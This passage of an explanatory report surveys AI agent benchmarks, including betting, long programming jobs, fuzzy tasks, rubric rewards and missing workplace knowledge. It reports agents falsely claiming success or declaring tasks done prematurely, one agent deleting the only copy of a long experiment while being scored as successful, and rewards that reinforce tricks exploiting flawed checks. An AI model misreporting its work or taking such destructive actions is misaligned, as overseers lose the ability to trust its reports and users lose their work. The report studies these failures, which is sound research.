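With *r* = 2 and *p* = 0.4, the stake is 10%. If the true chance is only 0.3, the formula gives a negative number and the agent should not bet. An agent that overestimates its chances by ten points will therefore keep making losing bets, and it will bet more when it is more confident.

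Each model played the season five times. All of them lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

The agents often failed to act on their own analysis, even though the analysis was the difficult part. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three critiques of its strategy, each correctly blaming a fixed draw estimate and too much weight on home advantage, but it didn't fix the problem. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for the Kelly stake but never used it, and that run ended with an accidental bet of 98% of the remaining bankroll on a single match. In 7 of the 25 runs, agents wrote code for the Kelly rule and then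 bet without it.

The losses themselves are less informative, because the odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3% and this is one of the hardest betting markets to beat. A person with two years' experience of football models had a week and made 5.1%, but by their own model they had a 38% chance of losing money. An AI researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%. One season isn't enough to show that either would reliably beat GPT-5.4.

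The researchers also graded each strategy against 45 criteria drawn up with professional bettors. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 26.5% of the points, the highest score of any model, while the experienced person earned 73.1%. When Opus 4.6 could read the criteria, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss shrank to 0.7% over three runs. A library of research papers and a different harness didn't help. Much of the shortfall therefore came from choosing a poor approach at the start, which would have hurt the models' results in a short season too. The study tested models from early 2026, so its results are weak evidence about GPT-6 or Claude Fable.

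### Stopping too soon

In 8 of the 25 betting runs, the agent declared the task complete before the season had ended. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote six "final season summary" documents while its bankroll, initially £100,000, fell from about £67,700 to £15,700.

An agent can complete a task without recognising that it is finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tests for this in simulated environments, where an agent must reach a goal and then report success. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, usually because it kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake only four times.

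Newer models still make the opposite mistake of claiming a success that didn't happen. In the robot tasks of *CodeActionBench* (2026), OpenAI's Astra wrongly claimed success on 15.0% of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus on 34.2% or 26.8%, depending on the harness. Astra failed only 20 times, so its rate reflects three false claims.

On long computer tasks, agents run out of time more often than they stop early. But *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) identifies 14 runs in which an agent stopped with plenty of time left after earning at least three-quarters of the available credit. The unfinished part may have been the hardest.

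### How much improvement a budget buys

Stopping early matters less if more work would achieve nothing. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Since 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that cutting the time by a further 1% takes around 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models started from a record set in March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments. The harness had to prompt them to continue, because agents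 often declare that they are finished before they have tried very hard.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains were noise. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

A pass rate would hide most of this. Both of the leading models would pass if the threshold were a 1% improvement and fail if it were 2%, and the failures would look the same whether the models were about to reach 2% or had stopped making progress. The curve of improvement against spending distinguishes these cases. The older models soon stopped improving. The newer ones kept going, but each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same gain, so every further improvement cost more than the last.

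METR compares this to picking apples. If agents can reach only the low branches, they beat people at first but fall behind once the easy fruit is gone, and a second run finds mostly the same apples. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely by adjusting the same few settings. This suggests that a narrow range of ideas limits agents more than accumulated slips do, because an agent held back only by random slips should gain more from further attempts. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found a similar pattern in long AI research tasks, where models were about equally good at running code but differed more in how they framed the problem and used feedback.

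The dollar figures depend heavily on how much a 1% improvement costs people. If it costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The figures also leave out newer models. METR tested neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

### Long programming jobs with good tests

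Agents can still complete some very long programming jobs. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests. Each request has a time limit of two to four hours and starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. One project takes an interpreter for the programming language Lua through five versions of the language. Another takes an old web application through a series of framework upgrades. The agent must pass every step, and most steps retest earlier functions.

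Of the 69 projects, 31 were completed by at least one model in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 18.5% of its attempts. If all the projects were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have completed about 56% of them at least once in four attempts, but it completed only 31.9%. It evidently kept failing at some of the same projects, so accumulated slips only partly explain its failures.

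These projects come with unusually good tests, such as the official test suite for a language or recordings of how the old program behaved. Many steps give the agent sample checks to run, but hidden checks usually determine the grade. Zeng and colleagues found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

Rahman and colleagues compared agents' work in software engineering and computer use. In software engineering, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages revealed the mistakes. In computer use, agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The tasks differ in other ways too, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. But agents can't easily supply such feedback themselves. According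 to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), self-correction without outside information doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse.

A more direct test keeps the agent the same and changes only how its work is checked. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes and used it to choose the best of several finished runs. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a run picked at random. On a benchmark of software repairs, the gain was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. By contrast, when Salle and colleagues improved the agents' memory by saving the full history to a file, no model's score clearly rose.

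Checking therefore probably matters more than memory in long programming jobs. The two are hard to separate completely, because a program's files also record what the agent has done, and an agent without them would need a much better memory. Even good tests protect only what they cover. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, losing weeks of computation, and the benchmark scored the task as solved.

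## Fuzzy tasks with no clear test of success

A fuzzy task is one whose goal is underspecified or whose result nobody can score cheaply, quickly and objectively. Writing a eulogy is an example. An agent repairing a program can at least run tests, but neither the user who asks for a eulogy nor the developer who trained the model has a test for one. Models might do badly at fuzzy tasks because developers have trouble training for them and users have trouble telling good answers from bad ones.

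Much paid work has no clear test of success. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, notes that the goal at work may be unclear and people may disagree about whether someone did the job well, whereas benchmarks mostly consist of well-defined tasks with easily verified results.

### What makes a task fuzzy

A task can be fuzzy in four ways, any of which can occur without the others. The table applies them to four examples. A maintainer decides which changes go into an open-source program, and merging a change means accepting it.

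| Task | Clear goal | Objective score | Time until feedback | Particular person to satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Yes, once someone has written the statement in Lean | Yes | As long as the computer takes to check it | None |
| Code change for merging | Partly, since a bug report leaves much unsaid | Partly, since tests cover behaviour but not quality | Minutes for tests, often days for a review | The maintainer |
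| Research agenda | Only loosely | No, though citations are a crude substitute | Years | Funders and colleagues, to some extent |
| Eulogy | Only loosely | No | As long as it takes to read aloud | The family |

Shortening a Lean proof is hardly a fuzzy task, because Lean can check every step again after each cut. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut its Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Nobody had to read either version to know that it was correct, though a person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Whether the shorter proof helps anyone understand why the hypothesis is true is a fuzzy question that Lean can't answer.

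The properties call for different remedies. If the goal is unclear, the model can ask what the family wants. Asking doesn't help with slow feedback. A season of football betting has a clear goal and an exact score, but in real life the final score takes nine months. Developers can shorten the wait by replaying old seasons, as KellyBench does, but they can't do the same for the next ten years of a research field. If the result has to please one person, that person may give quick, honest feedback, but too little to train on, and it may not apply to anyone else.

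### Why training needs a test

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to accepted attempts. Since a model makes a huge number of attempts in training, checking each one has to be cheap. The check also has to be correct, because training reinforces whatever earned the reward, including mistakes the check missed and tricks that exploited its flaws. Lean's proof checks meet both conditions. For eulogies, a developer would have to pay people to read every attempt, and the readers would disagree. Developers therefore train less on fuzzy tasks, or train with worse rewards, so models should improve at them more slowly.

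The progress of 2025 fits this argument. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes large gains from reinforcement learning on problems with easily verified answers. The best score on FrontierMath, which contains mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25% between January and October. On GPQA Diamond, which contains multiple-choice science questions at PhD level, the best score rose from about 75% to 85%. Most of these gains came without larger training runs, which suggests that the new training method was responsible.

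Epoch AI later looked for an acceleration in AI progress and found one on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. But it also found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code without outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data to compare with. A computer scores WeirdML, so difficulty in verifying answers can't be the reason. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not concentrated their training on this kind of set-up. A correct test that is easy to run makes fast progress possible, but developers also have to train models on similar tasks.

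The conclusion that fuzzy skills improve more slowly is the weakest part of the argument, because it holds only if little of what a model learns from proofs and programs carries over to other work. A model that has learned to look for gaps in its own proofs might also look for gaps in a legal memo. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that whether skills carry over in this way is the central question in interpreting recent progress.

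The evidence is also skewed towards tasks that a computer can score, because progress is easier and less expensive to plot on them than on tasks that only people can score. Most known examples of fast progress would therefore involve checkable tasks even if models were improving equally fast at everything. Naam calls this a selection bias towards "cut and dry" tasks.

### What a test is worth to the user

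A test also helps after training. Suppose a model gets a certain task right 5% of the time. If it makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each of 20 independent attempts. With a perfect checker, which accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, the user gets a right answer 64% of the time and otherwise knows that the model has failed. Without a checker, the user can't tell which answers are right, and picking one at random gives a 5% chance of success, the same as asking once.

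Most real checks are somewhere in between. Let *s* be the model's success rate, and suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also a share *f* of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is then

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

The table shows what happens if the user takes the first accepted answer, again with a 5% success rate and up to 20 attempts.

| Share of wrong answers accepted | User gets a right answer | User gets a wrong answer | No answer accepted |
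|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (perfect checker) | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| 1% | 59% | 11% | 29% |
| 10% | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 100% (no checker) | 5% | 95% | 0% |

Wrong answers outnumber right ones 19 to 1 here, so a checker that lets through one wrong answer in ten leaves the user with a wrong answer almost twice as often as a right one. Further attempts hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only raise the chance of a right answer to 34%. The same checker is much more useful on an easier task. If the model succeeded half the time, 91% of accepted answers would be right.

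A good checker therefore matters most on tasks that a model usually fails. This helps explain how models can prove open theorems. A model can fail hundreds of times and waste only computing time, and one correct proof is enough. A model that wrote one excellent eulogy in 20 would be much less useful, because a mourner would have to read all 20 to find it.

The 64% is too high, because a model's attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, as METR's data show. Repeated attempts can still help without a checker when the answer is short, such as a number. The user can take the most common answer, which works as long as the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. This doesn't work for eulogies, because no two are the same.

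### The limits of METR's messiness ratings

The best-known early evidence on fuzzy tasks comes from Kwa and colleagues, who found that models did worse on METR's messier tasks. But some of the 16 kinds of messiness they considered, such as limited resources or a changing environment, have little to do with fuzziness, because an objective test can still score an agent under either condition.

The tasks also covered only the tidy end of the scale. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Every task was also scored by computer, and METR says, in a passage that Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". The study can therefore show that disorder makes tasks harder for models, but not how models perform on tasks without automatic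 scoring.

### Code that passes the tests but fails the review

A better way to isolate the effect of scoring is to judge the same work twice, once by an automatic test and once by the person it is meant for. METR has done this with code from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. The benchmark then checks the model's change with tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed.

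For a study published in March, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. They decided whether they would merge each change, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

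The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these human changes. They generally thought the rest were close, and rated the average human change as 90% of the way to being acceptable. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect personal standards. METR allowed for this by treating 68% as a perfect score, so a model scored 50% if the maintainers would merge 34% of its changes.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, a model's score was 24 percentage points lower when it was based on the maintainers' decisions instead of the tests. Sometimes the maintainers objected only to the quality of the code, for instance because it was too long or didn't follow the project's conventions. In other cases the change broke something else in the program or didn't fix the problem.

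Each model had one attempt and no reviewer comments, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems. That is plausible for a project's conventions, which a maintainer could write down in advance. In those cases, the task was fuzzy mainly because nobody had told the model the whole goal.

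Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests taken from open-source projects may reject valid solutions, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. The tests were much more often too lenient, which is the more harmful error in training. A model rewarded for passing such tests would get full marks even for the half of its passing code that a maintainer would reject, so the reward would not teach it to avoid writing such code.

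A progress report by METR (2025) describes an earlier comparison that covered one model and 18 much larger tasks. The original human changes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The agent often wrote code that worked, but none of the changes METR reviewed was ready to merge as it stood. METR's own staff reviewed the changes, so the two studies are not strictly comparable. But a longer change gives a reviewer more to object to, and tests don't detect these problems if the program still behaves correctly.

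These studies provide better evidence of a gap than of slow progress. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the models' scores from maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that had held the record on the benchmark, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero. On scikit-learn, scores from maintainers rose faster than test scores. The models also got better at some things the tests don't measure. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

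### Tasks that only people can score

In November 2026, METR went further and included tasks with no automatic test. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This task is close to the researchers' own work and fuzzy in several ways. There is no list of what a good evaluation must contain, it may take months to learn whether an evaluation is useful, and the people judging the designs have particular needs.

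METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America. The same article reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both statements can be true if a design can clear the bar without being worth using, but the second makes the result sound like a complete failure. The rating is more informative because it shows both the current level and the change over a year.

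In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy has no proof checker like Lean, and a fluent argument with a hidden flaw can look much like a sound one. By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. They also found that models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks.

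Scoring such work is difficult because experts often disagree. Anthropic had this problem when it built TASTE, a test of judgement about AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers rated them. At first, researchers agreed with each other about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the raters discussed their disagreements and Anthropic dropped low-confidence ratings, agreement rose to 68%. The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals, and Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with its answers 77% of the time.

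Claude Fable 5 did best of the models tested. It agreed with the answers 48% of the time at low reasoning effort and 60% at the maximum. With only 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so at maximum effort the model was probably better than chance but worse than people. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements and it could not. Given the 53% figure, a reward based on one researcher's first impression would be close to random, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train on expert opinion.

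Models do better on a different measure from Anthropic. Wenbo reports in *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* that Anthropic took real research sessions and compared the next step proposed by a model with the one the human researcher chose. Claude Opus 4.7's proposal was judged better in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60%, though a step judged better may not lead to better results. The task is probably easier than comparing two whole research proposals, because a model in the middle of a session has a narrow question and plenty of context.

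Evidence on creative writing is thinner still. According to Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026), Anthropic said in April 2026 that Opus 4.7 was more "tasteful" than its predecessor, meaning that its work was closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great. But Anthropic was promoting its own product, and the remark was about professional work such as slides and documents. In late November, Mowshowitz wrote that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing, in the same newsletter that celebrated the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

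If he is right, the lack of a reliable reward is a better explanation than a shortage of examples. A shortage can't be the reason, because models are trained on more good prose than any person could read. But a eulogy can also fail because the model has no first-hand knowledge of the person who died, and no test of prose quality would fix that.

### Rewards without an automatic test

Developers have ways to train on fuzzy tasks. One is to write a rubric, which is a list of specific points that a good answer should meet. Another model then acts as a judge and decides which points each attempt meets. If *c*ᵢ is 1 when the attempt meets point *i* and 0 when it doesn't, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that point, the reward is

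*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

A rubric might require a eulogy to tell at least one story about the person, take less than five minutes to read aloud, and avoid phrases that would suit anybody. A model can check each of these requirements more reliably than it can judge whether the eulogy is good, and it can do so thousands of times an hour.

In the betting experiment, written criteria helped Claude Opus 4.6 a good deal, but its strategy was still much worse than the experienced person's. This suggests that not knowing the criteria was only part of the problem. The researchers gave the model the criteria while it worked and didn't train it on them, so the result is evidence about unclear goals rather than about rewards.

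A rubric can cover only what its writers can put into words. A eulogy could meet every criterion and still be lifeless. Training on the rubric makes this worse over time, because it rewards improvement only on the listed criteria.

Training also depends on the quality of the judge, so METR's philosophical arguments and Anthropic's TASTE are directly relevant, because both test how well a model can judge fuzzy work. Random mistakes by a judge needn't ruin the training. If the judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time and its errors are random, the better answer still earns more reward on average, and the difference will show over enough repetitions. Systematic mistakes, however, don't average out. If a judge tends to prefer longer answers, the model will learn to write longer answers, and more training will make the problem worse. A judge that is slightly better than chance could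 therefore be useful or harmful depending on the kind of mistakes it makes, which can't be determined from a single agreement figure.

### Good judgement on open-ended research

The most direct evidence that models can have good judgement on open-ended work comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026). In each of its eight AI research tasks, the participant designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent does the programming, so the results depend on choosing good experiments rather than writing good code. Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each task from 24 recruited experts. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power, meaning it could get equally far with about 43% as much.

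Models' efficiency at this has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best model would have matched the best human attempts less than four months before Opus 5.5 beat them by this margin. Such fast progress is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't learn research taste because nobody can write a test for it.

But the tasks in *TasteVal* are less fuzzy than they look. The method was open, but Jaffe and Sherburn could measure how far each attempt had got, which they needed to calculate an efficiency, and feedback arrived during the task. Setting a research agenda offers neither a measurable outcome nor quick feedback, since somebody first has to decide which questions are worth asking, and it may take years to find out whether they were. *TasteVal* therefore shows that models can choose well among many possible experiments when there is a result to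 aim for. METR's evaluation-design task has no such result, so it is closer to setting an agenda, and Opus 5.5 was only borderline on it.

### Is there a growing chasm?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

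Models certainly do worse on fuzzy tasks than on tasks with a clear test of success. Models that prove famous conjectures are only borderline at designing an evaluation, and as recently as 2025 maintainers would have rejected half of the code that passed the tests. It is less clear that the gap is growing. Showing this would require measuring both kinds of task on a common scale at two different times. METR's merge study did so, but its evidence of a widening gap was weak and it included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's ratings of evaluation design cover a more recent period, but a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into a rate comparable with the growth of time horizons. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

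Part of the disagreement may be about how to measure whether the chasm is growing. Suppose a model can do checkable tasks that take a person ten hours but fuzzy tasks that take only one hour, and both figures double every 3.6 months. After one doubling they are 20 hours and two hours, so the difference has grown from nine hours to 18. But fuzzy tasks are still about a year behind, as they were at the start. Someone who wants to know whether AI can take over a fuzzy job would care mainly about this delay, and the evidence doesn't show that it is getting longer.

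Whether work is verifiable or open-ended also fails to predict some results within a single company. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives estimated success rates for OpenAI's agents of 69% on communication tasks but only 43% on building research infrastructure, although software is usually easier to test than a written update. The communication tasks may have been easier, or the estimates may overstate the agents' success on fuzzy work, because a mediocre memo is harder to spot than broken software. OpenAI's researchers found that apparently finished assignments could contain mistakes that took substantial work to correct.

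METR could learn a good deal by asking the same maintainers to review new changes from Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra for the same 95 problems. The closer a model gets to passing every test, the more of any remaining gap must come from qualities that the tests don't measure. If the gap had stayed at 24 points for a year, that would support Kapoor and his co-authors much more strongly than any evidence now available.

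## Information that was never written down or is out of reach

Some of the code that maintainers rejected in METR's study broke conventions that nobody had explained to the model. Better programming wouldn't have prevented this, because the model didn't know the conventions. Most jobs depend on many facts of this kind, which people learn from colleagues, from experience or by trying things out. A model that lacks them will fail at the job, and so will a capable person who has just started.

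### Four kinds of missing information

Suppose a company asks a model to plan repairs to the pumps in a factory. The table shows four kinds of information the model might lack and what would supply each.

| What is missing | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully put into words | An experienced mechanic can hear that a bearing is wearing out | Demonstration: record many pumps, along with what the mechanic found inside them |
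| Facts that people know but never recorded | The engineers know that one pressure gauge sticks at 3 bar | Interview: ask the engineers |
| Records that the model may not see | A contractor keeps the repair history in its own database | Access: get permission to read it |
| Facts that don't exist until someone asks, tries or measures | Whether the night shift can manage without pump 4 on Thursday | Action: call the shift manager, or switch the pump off and watch |

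These remedies aren't interchangeable. A written description of the sound of a worn bearing would probably teach the model little, and a password for the contractor's database won't reveal that the gauge sticks. The mechanic's skill at hearing a worn bearing and the fact that the gauge sticks are both undigitised, meaning that no digital record of them exists. A more capable model can sometimes make up for a missing fact by guessing well. It might know that gauges of this type often stick and ask whether this one does.

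Each remedy also has limits. Engineers who have worked around a faulty gauge for years may not think to mention it, so the interviewer has to know what to ask. The contractor may have good legal or commercial reasons to keep its records private. Trying things out can take weeks, and switching off the wrong pump could stop production.

Everyday planning often needs several kinds of information at once. Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, from early 2025, quotes Jack Morris's remark that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend trip to Boston. It also considers planning a child's summer, where the parents know what the child enjoys, the camps know which places are still open, and the friends' families may not have decided anything yet. A planner therefore has to work out whom to ask, when to follow up and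 what it can safely assume.

### Polanyi's argument

The classic account of tacit knowledge is by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Cyclists can keep their balance, so they must know how to make the small movements that balancing requires. But they usually can't say what these movements are, and may have a completely wrong idea of them.
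2. The reason is that we know such details only by relying on them while we attend to something else. A batsman has to watch the ball, and will miss it if he looks at his bat.
3. Recognition works in the same way. We know a friend's face at a glance, but any description we could give would fit millions of other people.
4. Stating the details therefore isn't enough to pass on the skill. Medical students can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they learn to diagnose it by practising on patients under a teacher.

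Polanyi accepts that teachers do teach skills and that careful study can identify a cyclist's movements. But he argues that someone who has learned each movement separately must still discover the knack of combining them. Teachers also have to point at examples, from which pupils must discover by their own effort what the teacher knew but could not tell them.

The economist David Autor used this idea to explain which jobs computers did not take over. A conventional program follows explicit rules, so a programmer has to be able to state them. Bookkeeping and much clerical and factory work follow such rules, and computers took over many of these tasks. Most of these jobs paid middling wages. Employment grew in higher-paid professional and managerial work and in lower-paid personal services. Neither a manager judging a job applicant nor a carer helping someone out of bed could write down complete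 instructions for what they do.

### What neural networks changed

Neural networks don't need anyone to state the rules. A definition of a chair that requires four legs and a back leaves out stools, and one that requires only a flat surface at the right height includes coffee tables. Programmers could spend years on such rules, but a network trained on enough labelled photographs can recognise chairs without them.

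Polanyi's account of teaching helps explain why this works. A labelled photograph does the same job as a teacher pointing at a chair, and training finds what the examples have in common. His argument shows that people can't pass on tacit knowledge just by describing it, but it doesn't rule out a machine learning it from examples, as the medical students he describes do. Language models have learned grammar this way, although most native speakers can't state the rules they follow. Autor accepts that AI has removed the old limit, and adds that computers now learn things they can't explain to us.

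A model can learn a skill from examples only if someone has recorded them and the recordings include whatever the expert relies on. Recognizing chairs meets both conditions because the internet is full of photographs of them. Polanyi's example of medical percussion fails the second. A doctor taps the patient's chest and judges the result by both sound and touch, but an audio recording captures only the sound. A mechanic's skill at hearing worn bearings in a pump is an intermediate case. Pumps are easy to record, but the recordings are of little use unless someone also notes which bearings turned out to be worn.

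Tacit knowledge is therefore a weaker obstacle than it was for conventional software, and for many skills it has become a problem of collecting data. If this is right, models should improve soon after an industry starts recording its experts at work, even if the experts cannot explain what they do.

### When the information is in the files

Office work is useful for studying a different kind of failure because so much of it leaves records. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (June 2026) introduced a benchmark of 91 tasks from four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks. Specialists from companies such as Google and McKinsey helped write the tasks. The model has to produce work such as financial models and board presentations from nearly 2,000 files, which include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. As in a real company, the files are messy and sometimes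 contradict one another.

Claude Fable 5 did best, but it met every criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). This is partly because the standard is strict. If a task had 20 independent criteria and a model met each one 90% of the time, it would meet all of them on only 12% of tasks. But on 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria, so strictness doesn't fully explain the result.

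The models had access to everything they needed. Weaker ones often overlooked relevant files or handed in unusable work. Stronger ones more often missed some requirements, including details they had to piece together from several sources. Artificial Analysis also worked out how many files each criterion required a model to read. The strong models met about 55% of the criteria that required only the task's instructions, and about 40% of those that required five or more files.

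These figures suggest that finding and combining information is a significant difficulty, but not the largest one. The strong models failed 45% of the criteria that required no searching and 60% of those that required many files. If the two groups were otherwise equally hard, the extra searching and combining would account for about 15 of those 60 percentage points, or a quarter. The true share could be higher or lower, since criteria that draw on many files probably differ in other ways too.

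Newer models do better. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* had Claude Sonnet 5.5 in first place with 1811 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1781. Claude Opus 5, released in July, had 1653. The points are Elo ratings, which chess players also use. They combine the criteria with direct comparisons of quality between two models' work. On the usual Elo formula, a model that is *d* points ahead has an expected score of

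1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

against the other, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Sonnet 5.5's lead of 158 points over Opus 5 gives 0.71. Elo measures only how models compare with one another, so these ratings can't tell us whether the 3% has become 10% or 50%.

### Working out what nobody said

Sometimes a single message contains everything a model needs but doesn't state the conclusion. Drawing that conclusion from the situation and general knowledge is called contextual inference. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, by Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI (2026), identifies it as the main remaining weakness of strong agents. Models acted as customer support staff on 150 tasks in a simulated online shop for computer parts, which Surge AI built. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61% of the tasks.

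In one task, GPT-5 had to find support tickets marked "other" that were really about returns. One customer wrote that their son had used their card without permission, that they hadn't realised until the package arrived, and that they needed a refund. GPT-5 read the ticket but didn't reclassify it. A person would see that the customer has the goods and will have to send them back. GPT-5 could presumably explain how refunds work, so more access to the shop's records would not have helped.

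In another task, a customer who wanted a new graphics card added that the name on their account "should be set to Sarah Kim". GPT-5 tried to change the name. Ritchie and colleagues think a human would immediately understand that Sarah Kim was identifying herself. That reading is more likely, but the wording is odd enough that a careful employee might well have checked.

Weaker models made more basic mistakes, such as putting a customer's loyalty tier in the field for a customer number. In an intermediate case, the database spelled the brand "Vortex Labs" without a space, which a model could discover only by trying other searches. Asked about the brand's graphics cards, Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for the name with the space, found nothing and reported that the shop didn't sell them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as a possible error and searched by product name instead.

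The study gives no count of failures at each level, so its ranking of weaknesses rests on the researchers' reading of the logs. It also covers no model released in 2026. But the examples show that "the model lacked context" can describe two very different problems. Either the information never reached the model, or the model had it and failed to infer what it implied.

### What a new employee learns in six months

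New employees also start without most of the information they need. In six months at the factory, they learn which gauge sticks, get a password for the contractor's database, find out whom to call about the night shift, and perhaps begin to hear when a bearing is worn. They also learn from their mistakes. A language model's weights, the values set during training, normally stay fixed once customers are using it, so nothing from one day's work at the factory carries over to the next unless something outside the model keeps a record.

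The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that this is a major obstacle to general-purpose AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes him as saying that people are useful less because of their raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. If an AI tool scores 5 out of 10 on a task, its user can keep rewriting the instructions, but in Patel's experience the tool improves far less than a human employee would. Mowshowitz replies that memory and light retraining can at least teach a model a user's preferences, though he doesn't expect them to bring radical changes.

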